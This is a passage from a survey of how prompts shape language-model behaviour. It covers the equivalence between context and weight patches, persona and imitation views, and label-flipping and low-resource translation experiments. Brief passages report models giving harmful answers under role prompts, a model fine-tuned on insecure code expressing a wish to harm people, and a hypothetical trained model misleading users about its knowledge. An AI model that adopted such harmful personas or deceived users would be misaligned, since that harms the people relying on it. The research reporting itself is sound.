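ΔW = W × (A(context, query) − A(query)) × A(query)ᵀ / |A(query)|²

Multiplying this by A(query) confirms it, because A(query)ᵀ × A(query) is the squared length, which cancels. The rest of the feed-forward layer then receives the same input as it would with the context. The formula requires only that A(query) isn't zero. The matrix is rank-one, with every row a multiple of A(query)ᵀ, so it has no effect on vectors at right angles to A(query).

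Suppose A(query) is (1, 1), the context changes it to (3, 1), and W has rows (1, 2) and (1, 0). W produces (3, 1) without the context and (5, 3) with it. The context adds (2, 0) to A(query), and W turns that addition into (2, 2). The squared length of the original A(query) is 2, so ΔW is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), divided by 2, which is a matrix of all 1s. Adding ΔW to W gives a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1), which turns (1, 1) into (5, 3), the same output W produces with the context.

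The same patch fails for another query. Suppose the second query gives (1, 0), and the context again adds (2, 0), making (3, 0). W turns (3, 0) into (3, 3), but the patched matrix turns (1, 0) into (2, 2). This query needs a different patch, with (2, 0) in both rows. Adding the fixed vector (2, 0) to the attention output would work for both queries.

In a real block, attention's output also bypasses the feed-forward layer through the residual stream. An exact match therefore needs a second correction, which adds A(context, query) − A(query) to the constant term at the end of the layer. Dherin and colleagues compare this added vector to function vectors, and the matrix correction to the rank-one edits that researchers use to change single facts in a model. They patch a deep network one block at a time, starting with the first, so that each block's output matches. Innocenti and Achour (2025),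 in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text, each with its own patch. In their small regression transformers, the last token's patches did not consistently align across blocks.

### When the change is one gradient step

Dherin and colleagues show that, for suitable weights, the patch is exactly one step of gradient descent. Their example uses linear attention and tokens that each hold an input and its output, (xᵢ, yᵢ), with the query written as (x, 0). The feed-forward layer is a single row, W = (w, −1), where w is an initial guess at the slope. They choose the attention weights so that each demonstration adds −η × xᵢ × x × (xᵢ, yᵢ) to the attention output.

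In one example, w = 1, η = 0.1 and the demonstrations are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which lie on a line of slope 3. For a query of 4, the demonstrations change the attention output from (4, 0) to (2, −6). W maps this to a prediction of 2 + 6 = 8, compared with 4 without demonstrations. The patch formula gives ΔW = (1, 0), which raises w from 1 to 2.

Training w directly on the two examples gives the same result. The errors, w × xᵢ − yᵢ, are −2 and −4. The gradient of half the total squared error is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w from 1 to 2.

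This match depends on hand-picked weights. For the general case, Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time and show that each resulting change in the patch is a gradient step on some loss. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra alone. If a number goes from 3 to 7 and then to 2, for example, each move can always be described as a step down a line, as long as the line's slope can change between moves. Their loss also changes with every token, and its definition already contains the change it is meant to produce. They think the informative part is the content of each step, which measures how much one more token alters the attention output.

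### Numerical checks and fine-tuning

The equivalence is exact, so any difference found in a numerical check must come from rounding or a mistake in the derivation. Dherin and colleagues ran such a check on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression. The outputs of its blocks with the context differed by about 0.000001 from their outputs with the context removed and the weights patched.

Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative because it could have failed. They took a one-layer transformer trained on regression and either placed examples in its prompt or trained its feed-forward matrix on the same examples, one at a time. The error on new inputs fell in much the same way in both cases, and the weight change equivalent to the prompt pointed in a similar direction to the one produced by training. This supports the stronger claim, but only for a network tested on the kind of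 problem it was trained to solve from prompts.

The equivalence between a prompt and a weight change does not require attention. Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer, a simpler relative of the LSTM that tends to be worse at in-context learning, and the formula still applied. With attention, the weight change from each further example shrank toward zero, while with the recurrent layer the changes never settled. Because both networks have these weight changes, any explanation of why one learns better from its prompt must come from how the changes behave.

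### Gemma 3 without its prompt

The original proof relied on constant terms that models such as Gemma and Llama lack. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other weights that can be changed instead. In Gemma, the two matrices that receive the attention output each get a rank-one patch. A change to the vector of scaling factors at the end of the layer accounts for the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the layer through the residual stream.

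They also prove a general condition for an exact patch. Adjusting the first part of the feed-forward layer must be able to compensate for any change in its input, and adjusting the last part must be able to produce any change in its output. Most current designs meet this condition, including mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. A block that ended by rescaling its output to a fixed size, with no adjustable factors, would not meet it, because a large enough shift in attention would exceed anything the layer could add.

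In the main test, the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 wrote a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Before each new token, Goldwaser and colleagues computed patches to replace the prompt and everything written so far, then ran the patched model without any context. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model's most likely token always matched that of the original model with the prompt. With a common 16-bit format, the tokens matched only 87.5% of the time, because the patches involve division by numbers close to zero. A more stable form of the patch brought this back to 100%. The method also worked with image prompts and with another model, Falcon-7B.

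The match is less surprising than it sounds, because the procedure computes the patches from activations recorded at every layer while the original model runs with the full prompt. So the patched model reproduces a result the researchers already have. Goldwaser and colleagues also point out that infinitely many patches would give the same output, and that in principle patching the last layer alone could reproduce the prompt's whole effect. A patch's location therefore doesn't show where the model uses the prompt.

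### One patch for every query

A harder test is whether a single fixed patch can replace a prompt for all queries. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, using the same small Gemma 3 model. They ran the model on sample inputs with and without an instruction and compared the attention outputs layer by layer. They used the average difference as the vector part of the patch and a least-squares fit to get the matrix part.

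| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with a fixed patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks. A fixed patch also made the model rewrite offensive comments roughly as cleanly as the instruction did, but the rewrites kept less of the intended meaning.

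Unlike the equivalence, these results could have turned out differently. They show that much of some prompts' effect is the same for every query, though this is much less true of the capitals prompt. Accuracy on the invented dictionaries also dropped considerably when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and function vectors similarly depend on format. None of this is evidence of gradient descent, because the patches come from the activations the prompt produced, not from training on correct answers.

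### What the equivalence explains

The weaker claim is true of every prompt, just as every prompt conditions a model in the weaker sense. Dherin and colleagues say that their formula holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network. A patch also exists for a prompt that makes the answers worse, so the equivalence can't explain why demonstrations help.

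A rank-one change to a matrix is always enough to produce one chosen output from one nonzero input. The patch has to be correct for only one query vector, so it would have low rank however complicated the prompt's effect was across queries. Its low rank therefore doesn't show that prompts make only simple changes.

In the Egypt prompt, the demonstrations move the attention output in a direction that leads to "Cairo". A theory of prompting needs to explain that movement, but the formula takes it as given and re-expresses it as an equivalent change to W. Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the model never computes it. Goldwaser and colleagues list the same limitation, noting that a transformer isn't necessarily executing a learning algorithm just because its context can be expressed as a weight change.

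The equivalence is still useful for measurement. It expresses both prompting and fine-tuning as changes to the weights, so researchers can test whether the patch for a prompt points in the same direction as a trained update. They can also use fixed patches to measure how much a prompt's effect varies between queries. Both uses require experiments on trained models, and the results may differ between models and tasks.

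### Objections from real language models

The main evidence for the stronger claim in language models comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, which compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models on six classification datasets. Fine-tuning used the same demonstrations as the prompt, once each and in the same order, and changed only some of the attention weights. The two prompted models correctly answered 86% and 89% of the questions whose answers fine-tuning had corrected.

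This overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, because prompting was much more accurate overall than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model's accuracy was 92.7% with demonstrations and 73.9% after fine-tuning. With demonstrations, it correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, which is about what we would expect from its overall accuracy. Across all six datasets, the prompted model's accuracy averaged 75.5% and its overlap with fine-tuning averaged 86%. The overlap was therefore higher than accuracy alone would explain, but this may be because both methods corrected the easier questions.

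*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* also reports that prompting and fine-tuning moved the attention outputs in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that much of this similarity came from how the earlier paper measured it. The earlier paper scaled the vectors to equal length before subtracting the original output, which leaves part of that output in both differences. Two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell to 0.10.

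Deutch and colleagues then repeated the comparison on networks with random weights, which cannot learn in context. These networks scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. But on a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, the trained model did better on three of the five.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference between fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using the error at the final output, which depends on all the later layers. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. They designed a variant of gradient descent that respects this order by training each layer on its own provisional prediction. This variant raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

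*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the regression studies show that a transformer can simulate gradient descent, but not that a language model does. The networks in those studies trained directly on prompts full of regression examples, while language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built weights are also unrealistic, because at the size of LLaMA-7B, two of the attention matrices would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, far more than in the real model. Von Oswald and colleagues had themselves expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

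Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. The model's ten most likely next tokens after prompting overlapped less with those after fine-tuning than with those after the same prompt with its examples reordered. Poor fine-tuning may explain part of this gap. On news classification, fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of only 42%, compared with 69% for 512 examples, and the researchers suggest that the model overfitted the small sets.

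Their argument from order doesn't depend on how well the fine-tuning worked. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter, but the order of demonstrations in a prompt often does. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, but in LLaMA-7B it was much less sensitive to order than prompting was. Prompting's sensitivity to order counts against any account in which the model treats the demonstrations as an unordered set, including the simplest Bayesian ones. It doesn't affect the weaker claim, because each ordering of the examples has its own patch.

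## The view that a prompt sets up an author to imitate

People wrote almost all of the text that language models learn from, and what a person writes next depends on what that person knows, wants and tends to get wrong. To predict such text well, a model has to take into account who is writing. On the imitation view, a prompt implies a writer, a kind of document and a situation, and the model continues the text as that writer probably would.

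### Prompts as the openings of documents

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, drew from this idea the practical rule that a good prompt is one a person would continue in a way that completes the task. By this standard, "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence is a poor prompt, because many documents that start this way would continue with more French, as GPT-3 often did.

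They tried two formats after which text other than a translation is less likely to follow. One puts "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. The other describes a masterful translator who flawlessly translates the phrase. The table gives two sizes of GPT-3 's scores on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Smaller model | Larger model |
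|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original GPT-3 format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In the larger model, the labels alone did better than ten demonstrations in the original format. A single demonstration made the labels less effective, apparently because GPT-3 continued the demonstration and the query as parts of one story. There is less evidence that GPT-3 was imitating an expert. The masterful translator prompt scored 3 points higher than the plain labels in the smaller model and 0.4 lower in the larger one, so most of the gain may come from making clear that a translation should follow.

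Reynolds and McDonell also warn against picturing a single writer, because the output distribution covers everyone who might have written the prompt, which they call "a superposition of authors". For example, a request to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes might be the start of a comic dialogue with an increasingly exasperated helper. Writing the prompt as a lesson between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and makes the comedy less likely.

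### The same sum in a textbook and a forum post

Suppose a prompt ends with "17 × 24 =", and that careful writers get such sums right 99% of the time and careless writers 60%. An accurate imitator should then give the correct answer, 408, a probability of

p(408 | prompt) = p(careful | prompt) × 0.99 + p(careless | prompt) × 0.60

If the sum appears in a textbook, the probability that the writer is careful might be 0.98, and the formula gives 0.98. In a misspelled forum post, that probability might be 0.2, and the formula gives 0.68. If the post already contains two wrong sums, the writer is almost certainly not careful, and the formula gives 0.60.

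The remaining probability should go to mistakes people make, such as 388, which results from dropping a carry. In all three cases 408 is still the most likely answer, so a program that always picks the top token would print it each time. The top answer changes only when the implied writer would usually be wrong.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested a version of this on small transformers. Every equation in their training data began with a label for its writer, and every operator had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. Truthful writers used the true meaning of each operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful writers at most 20%. The data also included new writers whose equations covered only some of the operators. For the operators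 a new writer hadn't used, the network gave the true answer more probability if the writer had been truthful on the operators they had used. Results became erratic when the data contained no group of writers who were truthful across operators.

Evidence from large language models is harder to interpret. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that putting an arithmetic mistake into a partly worked solution lowered accuracy by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. If models simply imitated whoever made the mistake, the better predictors should have lost more accuracy. However, post-training teaches these models to continue as an assistant who corrects mistakes. A small model might also carry a wrong number forward without inferring anything about the writer.

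### Evidence that models infer a writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes infer a rough version of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences affect what the models write. To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article has one author, who believes one set of statements, another set, or both, and trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles without author names.

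A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting activations to their average over A-type articles, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time. The encyclopedia's articles contradicted one another, so the network had no single set of beliefs to learn, but it could still keep to one author's beliefs within an article.

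As evidence from a real model, Andreas cites tests by Lin, Hilton and Evans on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. A prompt that attributed its answers to a "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also included a statement that the professor wanted to answer truthfully, so the result doesn't separate the effect of an implied writer from the effect of an instruction.

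Joshi and colleagues looked for this inference about the author inside Alpaca, a post-trained model. They used a linear classifier to predict whether the model's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful, based only on its activations from the question. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, above chance but far from reliable. Many of these questions contain a false assumption, and the classifier may have been detecting that.

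A model can also infer something about a writer without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people shared something and wanted either recognition or an evaluation. In all six models tested, a linear classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of message. Yet three of the six often responded to the surface of the message, for example by criticising the code when someone shared a finished project. These results support Andreas's claim about inference more than the claim about its effects. They also show a complication in chat, where the user writes the prompt but the model continues as someone else.

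### The model and the character

A model that answers 388 in the forum post may still be able to multiply. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, published under the name janus, makes this point with an analogy to physics. The same laws of physics govern a student who passes a test and one who fails it, so a failed test doesn't reveal a flaw in the laws. The essay calls the trained network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra.

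Pretraining teaches a model to produce realistic text, whether or not it is correct, so a wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence about what the same network would produce from another. The essay quotes a Reddit user who got a correct answer by telling an AI to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself, though this is only an anecdote.

The distinction also applies to goals. A network can write both a villain and the detective who pursues him without having either character's goals. The essay argues that a predictive model can simulate characters with any goals, and with any level of skill that the model's own power allows.

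Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising performer. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and keeps to it. A chatbot typically doesn't commit to an object, and each answer only narrows the set of objects that would fit. If the player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final reply several times, the replies may name different objects, all consistent with the earlier answers. In the same way, a conversation narrows the range of characters the chatbot could be playing without settling on one. In the game, a model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers could commit to an object by recording it there.

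Shanahan and colleagues use this framework to classify false statements. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as champions. It is playing a helpful person whose knowledge stops at France's win in 2018. Such a model should give the same wrong answer each time it is asked, while a model that is making something up should give varied answers. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent in one setting, but it should change its answer depending on what the listener knows.

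Shanahan and colleagues deny that the network has beliefs or goals of its own. But they limit their analysis to base models, and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning.

### Conditions a prompt cannot express

A prompt fixes the tokens at the start of a text. Some conditions concern the finished text instead, such as "a reader would rate this letter as kind". Write C for that condition. To sample only from letters that meet it, a model would have to adjust its probabilities at every step:

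p(next | text so far, C) = p(next | text so far) × p(C | text so far, next) / p(C | text so far)

The fraction measures how much each possible next token changes the chance that the finished letter will be kind. A prompt cannot make this adjustment directly. It can include the words "a kind letter", but the model then predicts what people write after those words, including sarcasm and clumsy attempts. A program could generate many letters and discard the unkind ones, but if only one in a thousand is kind, it would have to generate about a thousand for each one it keeps.

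Fine-tuning can use a score for the whole output. Let r(y) be the reward for output y, and let β set the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Reinforcement learning with the usual form of this penalty has an ideal result:

new p(y) = old p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 20% of a model's letters are kind, and that kind letters earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β = 0.5, the share of kind letters rises to 65%, and with β = 0.2 it rises to 97%. The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence about the whole text.

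Real training can fall well short of this ideal. The model learns from outputs that it generates, so it gets little guidance on a property that those outputs almost never have. The score also doesn't determine why the letters are kind. The model might come to imitate kinder people or people who are hiding bad news, and the two groups would behave differently in other situations.

### From many characters to one assistant

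In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the imitation view to post-trained models. They propose that a model learns a wide range of characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their analogy, the model is like an author, and the user is mostly talking to a character in the author's story.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a bard or a ghost, and averaged its activations over the responses for each role. The main direction of variation among these averages ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the professional end. On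 the next nine directions, it was at least 27% from either end.

The difference seems to predate post-training. When the base version of Gemma processed the same responses, its activations had nearly identical main directions. Lu and colleagues also took the direction from the average role to the default assistant and added it to the activations of two base models. The models' completions of "My job is to" then included more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model can already imitate.

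Prompts can still move a post-trained model away from this default. Prompts that assigned a harmful role led the three models to give harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a role. Ordinary conversation can also move a model away from the default. In simulated chats, the activations stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. Their position depended mainly on the latest user message, and much less on their position during the previous response.

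When Lu and colleagues stopped activations from dropping below their typical value on this axis, harmful responses to the role prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The axis therefore affects behaviour, but it captures only part of a character. Angel and demon prompts moved Qwen about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Whether the default character replaces the others

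Outside the chat format, post-trained models still behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, it continued with the closing code of a notebook file, as if the line were part of one. They also cite a comparison of internal features before and after post-training, in which under 1% of the features were new.

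Other results show the assistant's preferences affecting text that isn't meant to be the assistant's. In one prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a probability puzzle or a request to help poison a water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so a model that only imitated users should favour neither side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

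A post-trained model therefore seems to have one strong default character and to keep many others that prompts can bring out. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default. The coin results suggest that the default also affects how the model imitates other people.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether characters explain everything an assistant does. If a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to play a character who knows about them and lies. Or it might switch, for those questions only, to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character lies, but whatever selects the character causes the system to mislead the user. The researchers expect much more post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character.

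### Whether "author" adds anything to "latent task"

The main objection to the imitation view is that it only renames the evidence view. In the formula that sums over possible tasks, t can stand for an author instead of a task without changing the mathematics.

The reply is that an author's traits go together. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a two-step process in which a persona produces a group of similar writers and each writer produces text. Evidence about one trait then changes the probability of others. In the forum example, bad spelling made a wrong answer to a multiplication problem more likely, which a list of unrelated tasks would not predict because spelling has nothing to do with multiplication.

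Joshi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On another set of common misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

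Marks and colleagues describe more surprising combinations. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people, and models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the wider harmful behaviour did not appear. Someone who inserts security flaws unasked may well be malicious, while someone who does so on request is following instructions. Because the code is the same in both cases, it is hard to explain the difference by the task of writing insecure code alone.

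These experiments changed the weights, so they support the imitation view of prompting only if prompts and fine-tuning affect characters in similar ways. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic has identified patterns of activity in a model, called persona vectors, that control character traits. Marks and colleagues report that both prompts and training data can shift the vectors for traits such as sycophancy.

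A defender of the evidence view could accept all this and count authors among the latent tasks. The imitation view would then be a claim about the prior, that traits which occur together in people also occur together in models. Some behaviour seems to contradict this. Few people who can do advanced mathematics would say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but models have done so. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray its character, much as a novelist who is bad at chess might write a grandmaster badly. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the imitation view hard to refute unless researchers can independently tell whether a mistake comes from the character or the network.

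## Whether a prompt can teach a model something new

According to the evidence, bias and imitation views, a prompt selects among abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. In the stronger form of the weight-change view, a prompt acts like training on examples, which can give a network an ability it lacked, so a prompt might do the same. The task-representation view is compatible with either answer, because a vector in the activations could represent a familiar or an unfamiliar task.

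### What would count as new

On every account, a prompt can supply new information. If a prompt states that "blick" means river in an invented language, a model can then translate "blick", although no training text contained that fact. The accounts differ on whether a prompt can also enable a model to carry out a procedure it did not learn in pretraining. Finding a word in a list and copying the entry beside it would not count, because a model can learn to do that from the many dictionaries and tables in its training data.

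Whether a model has learned a new procedure from a prompt or recognized a familiar one depends on how broadly we describe the procedure. Suppose that after a few demonstrations, a model labels good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar". Its training data probably never paired those words with reviews, so the mapping is new. But the model may only be following whatever convention the examples set, which is a very common pattern in text. If we describe procedures that broadly, almost any success counts as recognizing a familiar one.

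It is hard to test whether a prompt has taught a large model something new, because outsiders rarely know what the model was trained on. *COGITAO* (2025) is a framework of visual puzzles meant for testing models whose training data the researchers control. Its experiments with frontier models serve only as a reference, because developers don't disclose those models' training data.

Invented material doesn't fully solve the problem, since it may be widely available online. *ConlangBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on eight constructed languages, using chrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Without any special training, the model scored 60.5 from Esperanto to English but only 9.7 from Klingon. Esperanto takks much of its vocabulary from European languages, so its high score could come from exposure, resemblance or both. Training the weights on about a million tokens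 of paired sentences raised the Klingon score to 55.4. The network could therefore learn the language, but this doesn't show that a prompt could have taught it.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

Random labels often do little harm, but they contain no rule for a model to learn. Two experiments from 2023 used labels that followed a rule. The table shows what a model could rely on in each case.

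| Labels in the demonstrations | Label after an enthusiastic film review | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | The usual meaning and the pairing |
| Random | "positive" or "negative" | The usual meaning |
| Flipped | "negative" | The pairing, which contradicts the usual meaning |
| Meaningless | "foo" | The pairing |

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 demonstrations per class on a range of classification tasks. In one test, they flipped the labels in the demonstrations but still scored answers by the labels' ordinary meaning, so a model that fully adopted the reversed rule would score close to zero. When they flipped every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the reversed rule about 77% of the time. Accuracy did not fall below chance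 for any of the four sizes of GPT-3.

Instruction tuning made the labels' usual meanings harder to override. When every label in the prompt was flipped, base versions of Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% against the original labels, while the instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance. The instruction-tuned models were better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels, though, and scored 9.6 points higher at eight billion weights.

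Reversing a label requires little beyond existing skills, because a model can classify the review as usual and then swap the answer. The flipped test therefore shows that a prompt can override a habit, but not that it can teach a model to classify. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models still usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even at the largest number of demonstrations tested. On the evidence view, enough consistent demonstrations should outweigh any preference for the usual meaning, but the number that fitted into these models' prompts may have been too small.

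With meaningless labels, the smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored near chance on two of the harder tasks, while the largest scored over 80%. Another test required no language skill. The researchers drew points with 16 random whole-number coordinates and labelled each by whether a hidden weighted sum of the coordinates exceeded a threshold. Given 32 labelled points, the largest Codex model classified new ones with accuracy 19 percentage points above chance, compared with at most 9 for the smaller models. The training data very probably didn't contain these particular rules. The result is still modest, though, and the model may have already learned a procedure for fitting a boundary to examples during training.

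### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used a similar contrast to measure two abilities separately. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, regardless of which label goes with which input, while task learning uses that pairing. They measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with digits as labels, in prompts without instructions. Because even digits have associations ("0" tends to suggest negative), they drew a new assignment of digits to classes for every test question.

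The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and used GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy stayed much the same as models grew or prompts became longer. The smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With digits as labels, accuracy was low in small models and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 or more demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with correct, ordinary labels. The rise was smaller in natural language inference than in sentiment analysis, where the underlying judgement is easier.

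GPT-3 learned a mapping to digits in this study but failed to adopt flipped labels in the other. The two results are consistent because a digit has almost no earlier meaning to overcome. When Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly, models almost always did better with meaningless labels than with flipped ones.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning competed during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning. This supports treating the two abilities as distinct, but measuring them separately doesn't settle what task learning is. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might map the pattern in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

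All of these label experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and the sizes at which the abilities appeared probably don't apply to models trained on much more text. But *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* found in 2025 that small models still fail with inverted labels, which suggests that the difficulty remains.

### A grammar book in the prompt

A language that barely appears in a model's training data is a richer test than a pair of labels, since it has thousands of words and many interacting rules. Tanzer and colleagues introduced such a test in 2023 using Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. The model receives all or part of a grammar of about 500 pages, along with a word list and 375 paired sentences (as described in *Cartridges*, 2025), and must translate between Kalamang and English. Models at the time translated some sentences reasonably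 well but did worse than a person who had studied the same materials.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book was responsible by giving its translated examples and its explanations separately to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores are again chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
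|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of its benefit. Adding the explanations didn't improve translation into English. It improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary, because a prompt's score correlated closely with the share of the test words it contained. This correlation doesn't rule out some use of the grammar, since a prompt with more Kalamang words may also contain more rules. But 800 tokens of well-chosen examples produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did, so the model probably relied mostly on matching words.

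The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini on the book's paired sentences. The fine-tuned model scored 6 to 12 points lower than Gemini did with the same sentences in its prompt. The researchers suspect that Gemini's extensive post-training made it hard to fine-tune. Even so, the comparison shows that a prompt can convey more of a new language than a weight update on the same sentences, at least with this training method.

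### Invented grammars without examples

Testing translation with Kalamang leaves two uncertainties, because a sentence rarely has one right translation and a model may guess from its knowledge of other languages. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) removed both by using invented pairs of languages with new vocabularies. Each grammar rule gives matching structures in the two languages. In an example with English and Japanese, one rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. Other rules pair "open" with "akemasu" and "the box" with "hako wo", so "open the box" becomes "hako wo akemasu".

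The prompt contained a grammar and a sentence to translate, but no translated examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini nearly always translated the shortest sentences exactly right when given the smallest grammars, which had about 25 rules. So explanations alone can be enough for a model to translate, contrary to the broader conclusion that Aycock and colleagues drew from Kalamang. Accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and it also fell for sentences of more than 20 words.

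The mistakes suggest that the models had more trouble applying a long list of rules without slips than following an unfamiliar kind of rule. Changing the word order made little difference, even for object-verb-subject order, which is the basic order in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. Most of GPT-5's errors involved single words, such as choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, copying the source word or leaving a word out.

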